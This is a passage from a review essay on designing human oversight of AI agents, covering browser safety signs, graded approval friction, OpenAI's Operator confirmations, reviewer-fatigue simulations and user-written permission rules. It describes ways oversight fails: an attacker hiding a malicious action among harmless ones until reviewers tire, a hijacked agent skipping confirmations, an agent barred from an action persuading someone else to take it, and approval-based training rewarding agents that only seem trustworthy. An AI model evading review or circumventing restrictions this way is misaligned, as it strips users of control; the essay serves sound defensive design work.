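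Thompson and colleagues ran the largest test of removing a safety sign. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the extended-validation badge from 1% of people using the standard version of Chrome and compared them with another 1% who still saw it, with millions of users in each group. On sites with these certificates, both groups submitted about 43.5 forms per 100 page visits. They also accepted Chrome's offer to fill in card details about equally often and spent about as long on each page. The clearest difference was that people who saw the badge clicked it to open the information panel on 0.25% of page visits, while the other group opened the panel on 0.02%.

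The figures are usually taken to mean that the badge was useless and Google could safely remove it, which seems right. They also show that removing it made no measurable difference to how carefully people behaved. If the badge had been making many people feel safe enough to hand over their details, some of them should have hesitated once it disappeared. However, the experiment covered only legitimate sites, so it could not measure password theft.

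The padlock affected what people said they would do. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed each of 1,880 participants a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a tune icon or no icon in the address bar. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% for the tune icon and 50% for no icon. Among those in the no-icon group who mentioned the missing padlock, only 17% said they would continue.

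This study is the best evidence that removing a sign of safety can make people more cautious, but it is weak support for removal. The shop was legitimate, so the extra caution was misplaced, and the study had no fraudulent shop to show whether removing the padlock would increase caution more there. Participants were also used to seeing a padlock and may have thought its absence meant something was wrong. That reaction should fade once no site displays one. The researchers acknowledge that asking people to assess a shop's security makes them think about icons they would normally overlook.

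An experiment by Ma, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, comes closest to measuring harm. They sent phishing attacks to 266 users and varied whether the connection was encrypted. According to von Zezschwitz and colleagues, more people clicked phishing links or entered passwords when they saw signs of HTTPS. So a sign of safety may well help phishers. But if participants' browsers labelled the unencrypted pages "Not secure", that warning could explain part of the difference.

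None of these studies measured whether fewer people fell for fraud after a browser removed its padlock or badge. They give good reason to think the signs helped little, and some reason to think the padlock did harm. It is still a guess that people became more careful once the signs were gone.

### Marking only the exception

Chrome now follows the general principle of leaving the safe state unmarked and marking only the exception. Thompson and colleagues illustrate this with a car's dashboard, which has a "check engine" light but no "engine OK" light. Drivers would soon stop paying attention to a light that was always on, and few would notice when it went out.

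Jackson and colleagues' results partly support the principle. People fell for misspelled addresses 48% of the time when the browser gave no warning, but only 11% when it showed a yellow "suspicious page" warning. Participants were looking for fraud, so a warning would probably help less in everyday use.

However, users who expect a warning on every dangerous page will treat the absence of one as a sign of safety. In the same study, one group read a help file that described both the green bar and the browser's phishing warnings. Several readers concluded that every phishing page would trigger a warning, so they trusted pages that had none. This helped them recognise a genuine but odd-looking PayPal page, but the group also fell for fake browser windows more often than the control group did.

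Attackers can exploit that expectation by making pages that trigger no warning. Netcraft's *Phishing sites react promptly to new browser changes* reported a dramatic rise in phishing sites using HTTPS after Chrome and Firefox began to warn about unencrypted password pages. Netcraft said only that the timing suggested a link. If there was one, the new warning led phishers to use sites that looked more legitimate.

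Browser makers could accept these drawbacks because encryption suited the principle unusually well. A browser can determine with certainty which pages to mark as unencrypted, and such pages had become rare. In 2016, when Felt and colleagues proposed new icons, just over half of page loads used HTTPS, so a strong warning on the rest would have appeared on nearly half of all pages. According to Google, the HTTPS share has been 95 to 99% since about 2020, so a warning would appear on at most one page in 20.

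### Shields, mode names and green ticks

Most of what an agent does meets neither of those conditions. Suppose it takes 100 actions in a session, and software can confirm that 60 are harmless because they only read files in the project folder. If the designer flags everything else, the user sees 40 flags and soon stops reading them. If the designer flags only the three actions that look suspicious, 37 unverified actions will look the same as the 60 harmless ones. Detection is imperfect, so some dangerous actions will go unmarked. Even the tracing software behind the Consent Ledger missed some violations.

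Marking only the unsafe state works much better for the agent's environment than for its actions, because the software can detect whether the sandbox is on, whether a recent checkpoint exists and whether the agent can reach the live customer database. In a product that turns the sandbox on by default, the designer can drop the shield icon and display "No sandbox" whenever the sandbox is off. That label would be rare, accurate and relevant to what the user does next.

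The name of a setting can also reassure users. "Safe mode" implies an outcome that no vendor can guarantee, whereas "Ask before sending or deleting" describes something the software can do. Claude Code puts the warning on the exception by including "dangerously" in the name of its command-line option for skipping permission checks.

Green ticks on finished work are a harder case. In the invoice example, an agent might report "✓ Emailed 14 invoices". This is true once the messages have gone out, even if Harlow received Hadley's invoice, but a busy user could easily read the tick as "every client got the right one". Labelling all unverified work would not help much, because most of an agent's work is unverified and the label would appear on nearly every line. A better report would leave out the tick and say what the software checked:

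> Sent 14 emails. File names match client names in 12. Nobody has compared the invoices with the orders.

Designers could keep ticks for results that something other than the agent has verified, with the name of the check beside each one.

### What users lose

Removing a sign also takes true information away from people who understood it. Someone about to run an agent on files from a stranger has good reason to ask whether the sandbox is on. If the product never mentions its sandbox, other users may distrust a sound safeguard, as half the participants distrusted a legitimate shop once its padlock was gone. They might refuse to delegate safe work, or insist on approving every command by hand, which would bring back the prompts that the sandbox was supposed to reduce.

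As a compromise, Chrome kept the information one click away. This works better when there is an icon to click. When von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked people where they would look to learn more about the shop's security, 50% clicked the padlock and 40% the tune icon, but only 16% clicked the empty space where an icon used to be. An agent could likewise have a plain settings icon that opens a list of its current protections.

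The list needs careful wording, because people can misread a panel as they misread a padlock. Among participants who had noticed that the padlock was missing from the tune version, 21% were willing to order before they saw Chrome's information panel and 78% afterwards. The panel stated that the connection was secure, which is all the padlock had meant, and added no evidence that the shop was honest. An agent's panel should therefore state the limit next to the protection: "The sandbox blocks changes outside this folder. It does not check what the agent sends by email."

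It is enough for designers to stop advertising a working safeguard and to answer accurately when users ask about it. They could also hide it to keep users nervous, much as some street designers have removed kerbs and signs to make drivers more careful. But users who wrongly believe that nothing protects their files will spend time on needless checks, and will have good reason to distrust the vendor when they find out.

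## Making friction rise with the stakes

A user who knows exactly what undo covers can still click "approve" without reading. Graded friction makes this harder for high-stakes actions. Routine actions run freely, while the time or effort needed to approve other actions grows with the harm they could do and the difficulty of reversing them.

Rough arithmetic shows why friction should rise with the stakes. Suppose one in 50 of an agent's emails goes to the wrong client, and each mistake takes two hours to sort out. A user who catches four in five of these mistakes spends perhaps 30 seconds reading each email and saves an average of 115 seconds (2% × 80% × 7,200 seconds). If the agent also misnames one file in 50, and each takes a minute to fix, checking every name saves only about one second per file. A prompt for each file would waste the user's time and make them less likely to read the next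 prompt. If users get so tired of prompts that they catch only one mistake in five, even the email check saves just 29 seconds per email, slightly less than the time spent reading.

Graded friction may also reduce offsetting, because handing over risky steps no longer saves as much time.

### A ladder of friction

The main options range from low to high friction. Hospital prescribing software has a similar range, from minor alerts that doctors can ignore to "hard stops" that block an order.

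| Rung | What happens | Example from the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Run silently | The agent acts and records the action in a log. | Reading the invoice folder |
| Notify | The agent acts, then tells the user. | Renaming 60 files, which undo can restore |
| Delay with undo | The agent acts after a countdown unless the user cancels. | Emailing a summary to a colleague |
| Confirm | The agent waits for the user's approval. | Emailing 14 clients their invoices |
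| Retype or second person | The user types a key detail, such as the amount, or a colleague must also approve. | Refunding a client £5,000 |
| Refuse | The agent will not do it, so the user must do it by hand. | Deleting the only copy of the accounts |

How much friction an action should have depends mostly on whether the user can reverse it, because a user can check a reversible action afterwards. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests requiring approval for actions such as a large, irreversible payment. For a wider range of actions, which should be easier to reverse, it suggests a log that the user can review later.

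Friction should also depend on the amount of money involved. A £5 refund and a £5,000 refund use the same tool and are equally hard to recover, but only the second deserves much of the user's time. The software should track the running total, since a hundred refunds of £50 cost as much as one of £5,000.

An action that affects other people should face more friction than one that affects only the user, because users can accept a risk to their own files but not a risk to a client's privacy on the client's behalf. Such actions can also be harder to undo than they look. A user can delete a public post in a second, but strangers may already have read it.

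Delaying an irreversible action gives the user time to cancel it. The delay requires no click, so users cannot get into the habit of approving. But it fails if nobody is watching during the countdown. Ten seconds may be enough for someone at their screen, but an agent that works overnight should hold its emails until morning.

Retyping an amount forces the user to look at it, although people can copy a number without thinking about it. A second approver may be less hurried than the user, but each may rely on the other to check. Shavit and colleagues also raise the possibility of a minimum review time, but leave open whether it would stop people from rubber-stamping. None of the studies described below tested these options.

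### Operator's three tiers

OpenAI built some of this graduated friction into Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The *Operator System Card* cites mistakes that are hard to reverse as one reason for the safeguards. According to *Introducing Operator*, the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" requires the user to supervise the agent as it works. Operator declines some tasks, including bank transactions and decisions about job applications.

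Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces part of Operator's instructions, which the researcher Johann Rehberger had extracted. According to this unofficial copy, the agent had to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. This is a good way to save the user's attention, because the one prompt comes just before the action that matters. But the rule covered moving files as well as making purchases, so some low-stakes actions got the same friction as expensive ones.

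Watch mode covers a whole site, so there is no need to classify every action there. However, it requires users to keep watching a system that usually works, and people tend to become complacent under those conditions. It also removes much of the benefit of delegating, since the user can't do anything else while the agent works.

Another weakness of the confirmations is that Operator's own model controls when they appear. When OpenAI moved the agent to a newer model, the confirmation rate in OpenAI's tests rose from 92% to 94%, and reached 100% for financial transactions. These are good results, but a confused or hijacked agent might skip the prompt when the user most needs it. Software outside the model can enforce a confirmation more reliably by holding a payment until the user approves it.

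Futurism quoted an early user of Operator who called it "simply too slow" and was annoyed that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that users do not always want fewer interruptions.

OpenAI kept the tiers in Operator's successor. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes an agent that combines Operator with deep research, a tool for writing long research reports. An OpenAI help page lists confirmations for high-impact actions, refusals of disallowed tasks, and watch mode on certain sites. OpenAI's decision to keep the tiers suggests that users tolerate them, but doesn't show that users read the prompts.

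### When asking more catches less

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens if reviewers get tired as an agent prompts them more often. If they instead stopped a fixed share of dangerous actions regardless of the number of prompts, more prompts would always be safer, though slower.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server, and deliberately included many hard cases. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Simple rules and a language model then gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. A simulated guard let an action run if it scored below a chosen threshold and asked a simulated reviewer about the rest.

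The chance that the reviewer judges a request correctly is

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

*l* is the number of requests already reviewed, and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. After *C* requests, reliability falls by *slope* with each request until it reaches the minimum, *r_min*. With C = 25, a slope of 0.02 and a minimum of 0.2, reliability is 1 for the first 25 requests, 0.5 at the 50th and 0.2 from the 65th onwards. A reviewer who sees all 125 actions therefore catches only one dangerous action in five for almost half the queue.

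Danger can get through because the guard never asks or because the tired reviewer approves. Raising the share of actions that the guard asks about reduces the first problem and worsens the second. Turan searched for the share that let the least danger through:

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
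|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the guard let through 42% of dangerous actions when it asked about roughly 64% of all actions, and 57% when it asked about every action.

This is a simulation with an assumed curve, and no human reviewer took part. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. Researchers have measured declines in human catch rates, but nobody fitted this curve to them. The model doesn't account for rest, so a reviewer is as tired after a break as before it. It also treats glancing at a file name as equally tiring as making a difficult decision about a live database. Finally, it assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, whereas participants in the Consent Ledger study approved 24% of dangerous requests even with the best interface.

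The 64% is also a poor target for a real product. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, so even a perfect guard would have asked about roughly two-thirds of all the actions. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary use, so the best share to ask about is probably much lower. The useful general conclusion is that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about only some if reviewers tire quickly enough.

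As users tire of reviewing actions, an attacker who can influence the agent could hide a malicious action among harmless ones and wait for the user to stop reading. In the simulation, when the guard prompted the user on 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When the guard prompted on 26%, the attack did not start to work until about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, its success rate matched the highest it reached against the stricter guard, so prompting less often delays this attack but cannot prevent it.

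### Timing checks to save work

Users of multi-step agents also lose time if they check too rarely. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use existing agents on tasks such as travel planning and image editing. Seven disliked checking only at the end. If the result looked wrong, they usually searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there.

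Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when an agent should pause. For each possible pause, the model adds up the time to check the work so far, the time to finish the task if everything is correct, and the extra time needed if something is wrong. The extra time depends on where the first error occurred, so the model weights each possible position by its probability. It then works backwards from the last step and picks the pauses that minimise the user's expected total time.

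The model places pauses closer together when the agent is likely to fail. In a five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time and later steps 85% to 90% of the time. Once the user has verified the first step, the fastest schedule has them check after the second and third steps, then again at the end. Even an agent that gets 91% of steps right will complete 12 in a row without an error only about a third of the time.

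Well-timed friction can save time, and people may like it. In a test of the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's pauses and once with a check only at the end. The pauses reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the pauses, and 77% disagreed that the pauses disrupted their work.

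Pauses cut the time taken by about 29% when the agent made its error early and by 2% when it made it in the middle, but added 4.5% when it made it late. Nearly every trial contained an error, which favours checking. A more reliable agent would need fewer pauses, and they would save less time.

The model accounts only for time, so it doesn't distinguish mistakes that take a long time to redo from mistakes that cause harm. If an agent emails the wrong client as its last step, there is almost nothing to redo, so the model assigns little value to an extra check before sending. But irreversible steps such as paying, sending and publishing often come last. A good design would use both early pauses, which save work, and a check just before the final step, which prevents harm that nobody can undo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless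 of the system's estimate of its own accuracy.

### Letting users set the rules

A designer could let users choose the level of friction for each action instead of setting it in advance, since users know which risks they are willing to take. Yan (2026) compared this approach with two alternatives in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages.

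One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | User-written rules |
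|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but after statistical adjustment they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from approving every action remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

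Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent prompted them, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule. Before the task, participants had said how they wanted the agent to handle a set of example actions. When an overreach prompt matched an example they had answered with "never", they still approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

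It is unclear why people with rules approved so much. Selection could be part of the reason, because a "never" rule removed the prompts its author would have been most likely to deny. But when automatic blocks and approvals are included, 60% of overreach still went ahead, compared with 40% when users were asked about every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already taken precautions, which would be a form of offsetting. The study did not test this, and participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

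There are other reasons for caution. Overreach was not always harmful. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call many travellers would welcome. No real money or data was at risk. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, though the original random sample gave a similar result.

The results for automated review are also relevant to graded friction, because that group got about half as many prompts and still saw every case of overreach. If fewer prompts made people more alert, this group should have denied more of them, but it approved slightly more. Even 18 prompts is below the 25 at which Turan's simulated reviewer starts to tire, so the test was too short to measure fatigue. The results do show that people can approve many unrequested actions before fatigue is likely to matter.

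"Ask" can give little protection, even though it looks like a cautious middle option. Yan suggests that before users choose it, the software show them which actions would prompt them again. After a user has approved several messages to the same person, the software could offer to allow that recipient while still asking about new ones. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. For actions with severe consequences, the designer should probably set a minimum level of protection that users can raise but not casually lower.

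### Who decides what is high-stakes?

This approach depends on assigning each action the right level of friction. A dangerous action set too low runs without a check, and if routine actions are set too high, users may turn prompts off altogether, as they had in many of the incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected.

When software judges the stakes poorly enough, graded friction turns back into a prompt for almost every action, as Turan's test shows. He set a penalty of 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for a needless prompt. Before he accounted for fatigue, the policy with the lowest penalty was to ask about almost everything, because the guard could not catch every dangerous action without also flagging nearly all the safe ones. A stronger language model helped only a little.

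Reviewers may not agree on the right answers either. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The result may not apply to human reviewers, and assigning different attitudes made some disagreement inevitable.

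People agree much more when asked what a tool does. In Yan's study, three annotators labelled 120 tools by whether each could delete, send or spend, how sensitive its data was and whether it affected anyone else. Their agreement was 0.88 to 0.89 on similar scales. The two studies are not directly comparable, but they suggest basing the ladder on facts that people can settle, such as whether a backup exists, how much money is involved and whether the recipient is new. People in an organisation can still argue about where to set the limits, but they only have to do so once.

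Software makes mistakes even about what a tool does. Yan had a language model sort tools into categories from their names, descriptions and input formats, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but increased the share of other tools that were needlessly interrupted from 4% to 7%. Asking the user helped little because the model was often confident when it was wrong. The test set included many ambiguous tools, so everyday performance may be better. But the labels describe the tool in general, so an email tool gets the same label whether it writes to one colleague or to every client.

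Harm can also come from several steps that each seem minor, as with the auditor's report in the Consent Ledger study. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is barred from a certain action but allowed to send email, which it uses to persuade someone else to take the action. A ladder applied to each step separately will miss both problems, so the software also needs to track where data came from and the combined effect of the steps.

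Finally, users may assume an action is safe because the agent did not ask about it, much as some people in the browser experiments trusted pages without a phishing warning. The better the prompts seem at finding real problems, the more tempting this assumption becomes.

The report at the end of a task can correct it by listing the most consequential actions that ran without a prompt:

> 57 actions ran without anyone reviewing them. They include 14 file deletions, which you can undo until Friday.

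## Keeping users involved in consequential steps

Graded friction controls when an agent stops for the user, but the user can still click through a well-timed prompt without thinking. Having the user carry out part of the consequential step makes that harder. In the invoice example, the user might choose the client for each invoice before seeing the agent's choice, instead of approving a finished list.

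The case for keeping users involved is that people notice errors more easily in work they have helped to shape, because they have already thought about what the result should be. Software developers describe finding the code unfamiliar when an agent does everything. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that reviewing an agent's code was like reading somebody else's handwriting. Another wanted to change something as small as a font size and spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the code worked.

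Taking part in consequential steps could reduce complacency, because it gives users something to do besides watching. It could also reduce habituation, since questions whose answers vary are hard to answer by reflex. But if taking part makes users feel more in control than they are, they may offset these benefits by delegating riskier work.

### Four ways to take part

The most common method is to review or edit the agent's plan before it starts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes this method in Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent. Someone buying museum tickets can change the plan so that the agent uses the museums' own websites instead of resellers. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed go further by splitting a job into pieces that they can test separately. When planning stalls, one of them writes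 the core of the code and leaves the rest to the agent. They accept this extra work because changing a design takes less work than repairing finished code.

A second method is to have the user choose between options. An agent booking a hotel could show three rooms with their prices and cancellation terms, so that the user has to compare them. A yes-or-no prompt makes the agent's pick the default. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervising a web agent asked for this kind of choice and were frustrated when the agent picked one of several reasonable products without consulting them. The agent still draws up the shortlist, though, and may leave out the best room.

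Users can also commit to their own answer before seeing the agent's. For example, before an agent issues a refund, a bookkeeper types the amount she expects, and the software compares it with the agent's figure. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer one has already seen. The software can also hold the refund if the two amounts differ, even if the bookkeeper has stopped paying attention by then.

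Finally, users can occasionally do the whole task by hand to stay familiar with it. This method takes the most time. Suppose a monthly invoice run takes two hours by hand and 20 minutes with an agent. Using the agent every month saves 20 hours a year, and doing every third run by hand loses 6 hours and 40 minutes of that.

### Evidence from before agents

Committing to an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick judgement so that people think analytically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to work through a checklist or name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

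In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing on people making decisions with AI advice. It reduced over-reliance on the AI significantly more than explaining the advice did, but people tended to prefer and trust the less protective designs. People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking, also benefited disproportionately. Cognitive forcing may therefore be least helpful to the users most inclined to click through a prompt.

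The burden on users could be greater with agents than with decision aids. People using a decision aid are already thinking about the decision, but an agent's user has usually turned to other work and must stop it to answer.

In 1996, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a temporary return to manual control. Participants in a flight simulation did several tasks while an automated system monitored the engine, and they were supposed to notice when the system failed. Partway through, the researchers had some of them briefly monitor the engine themselves. After the automation took over again, these participants caught more of its failures.

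The result supports temporarily returning control to people, but it concerns attention within a single session, so it doesn't show that occasional practice preserves a skill over months or years. Engine monitoring is also easy to hand back to a person because the gauges show everything the operator needs, whereas a user who takes over a half-finished coding job must first find out what the agent has done.

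### Busy, confident and wrong

Experiments with agents show that keeping users active is not enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a defect that the checks missed in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

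Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had simply accepted the agent's work. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
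| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by different routes, one through a general check and one by reading the code.

The largest drop-off was between checking something and checking the right thing. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code would not reveal the error. A good test was to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. To think of that test, the user had to work out the correct answer without the agent's help, which takes the same mental work as committing to an answer first.

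Such checking takes time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time includes the repair, so it overstates how long they took to find the defect.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had actually worked, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants made extra checks about as often as before but targeted them better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because every participant received the feedback and there was no group without it for comparison.

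Their renewed care may also have been short-lived. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that a single success can be enough to make people less careful again.

### Why a good plan can mislead

Editing a plan cannot prevent mistakes that arise after the agent starts work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, which let them edit plans, take over the browser and approve actions. Across three assigned tasks, 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to compare an aquarium's annual pass and daily ticket prices. In six attempts at this task, the agent could not find the child price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed,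 but none of the three worked out the correct answer.

A sensible plan can also make people less suspicious. In a second study, participants judged finished tasks using one of three summaries. They identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries covered different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

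Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues put a lot of effort into planning with the agent, then treated the plan as a faithful record of what it had done. One read only the plan and the result. For these developers, helping with the plan seems to have replaced checking the agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues, which found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust agents appropriately.

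For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new interface and four with a version of the original. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
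| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging from the percentages and averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new interface. They also found errors faster with it, but were more confident when they missed one, possibly because it put green ticks beside requirements the agent claimed to have met. With 12 participants, all these differences are uncertain. The gain in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just statistically significant.

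Participants in the third study did not help plan or carry out the tasks, so the study tested only a better way to review finished work. Its results still give designers reason to be wary of judging an involvement feature by how confident users say they feel.

### Watching through the agent's eyes

Watching an agent closely can narrow what a person notices. Tang and colleagues built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a deceptive design that steers people towards a choice they may not want. Examples include a pre-ticked box to share personal data and an extra item slipped into a shopping cart. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings they could pause or skip.

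Supervision seemed to help overall. Tang and colleagues' table shows that it improved avoidance in ten of the 16 tasks, made no difference in four and reduced it in two, although they write that it improved avoidance in 14. The improvements included a rise from 33% to 80% when the box was ticked in advance. Participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, which protected them even if they had not spotted the trick.

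Operator was partly responsible for the supervised participants' better results. When it ran alone in an earlier part of the study, it avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised participants did worst on those five, with avoidance rates from 25% to 82%. On four of the five they still did better than people working alone, but the agent had left them the hardest decisions. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough.

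Several participants lost sight of the alternatives and looked only at the product the agent had selected. One accepted its choice of bin bags, but said after seeing the website again later that they would have picked a different one. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. Trying to understand the agent took attention they could have given to the website.

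This is a good reason to show users the options before the agent picks one. If users only watch the agent click on a product, instead of comparing three themselves, they may never find out what the alternatives were.

### Does overseeing agents erode the skill to oversee them?

Even a well-designed question is little use to users who have lost the skill to answer it. Bainbridge described this loss of skill, and Mitchell and colleagues sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that newcomers may never develop the skill.

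Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible second effect through the agent's training. Developers often use people's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve fluent summaries without reading them, training may favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. Users then have even less reason to look closely. This could happen without any developer intending it. They present it as a risk and have not measured it.

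Their evidence that skills decline is suggestive. It includes users' own accounts, a review of research on students who rely on chatbots, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this directly measures whether months of overseeing agents make someone worse at catching the agents' mistakes.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows why a decline in skill would matter. Beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Participants with more experience of agents did no better or worse than the others. The experiment therefore found no sign that using agents had damaged their skill, but a single small experiment could easily miss a slow decline.

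Mitchell and colleagues sort possible remedies into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change their mind. |
| Decision design | The agent works within set limits, and users review related actions as one batch. |
| Behavioural monitoring | An organisation watches for reviews that get shorter, or plants known errors. |
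| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the underlying task without AI. |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise and do not gain from approving. |

Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of these. Other researchers have tried parts of the first two groups on agents. Hossain and colleagues tested clearer approval prompts, Yan tested limits that users set themselves, and Zhou and colleagues tested better-timed reviews. Dissanayake and colleagues gave their participants feedback, a form of training, and got the most encouraging result of its kind. The evidence for having users commit to an answer before seeing the system's comes from research on decision aids, and regular manual practice is still only a proposal for people who use agents.

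Several remedies also need an employer to organise them. For example, a company can appoint a reviewer who gains nothing from approving the work, but someone using an agent at home is both the reviewer and the person who wants the job finished.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while they try to follow a plan with many steps. That difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. The feedback experiment suggests that people can learn to check agents better when they find out what they missed, but in ordinary use they often never find out.

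Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but they argue that users rarely study explanations in depth and that no interface can make up for a long shift or a reviewer's lack of the right expertise. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a carefully designed interface made review faster but didn't help people catch more errors, which supports these doubts.

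The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as agents become more reliable and better at following users' intentions. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this will happen, and that training on users' approval could reward agents for seeming trustworthy. Their reply is convincing for irreversible actions today. For routine work, it may not be worth people's time to stay in practice at a task they will seldom need to judge.

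### When taking part is worth the time

Taking part seems most likely to help users detect defects when they work out the correct result themselves and compare it with what the agent has done. Most of the people who found hidden defects did something like this. Reviewing the agent's plan, summary or list of completed requirements is a weaker check because the user is relying on the agent's own account of its work. Such a review may still help settle what the user wants.

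In the invoice example, a prompt that compared file names could not catch an invoice saved under the wrong name. The user might catch it if the software showed the invoice with the client's name hidden:

> **Who should get this invoice?**
>
> 40 folding chairs, delivered 12 March: £1,860
>
> Harlow Ltd / Hadley & Co / Another client / I don't know

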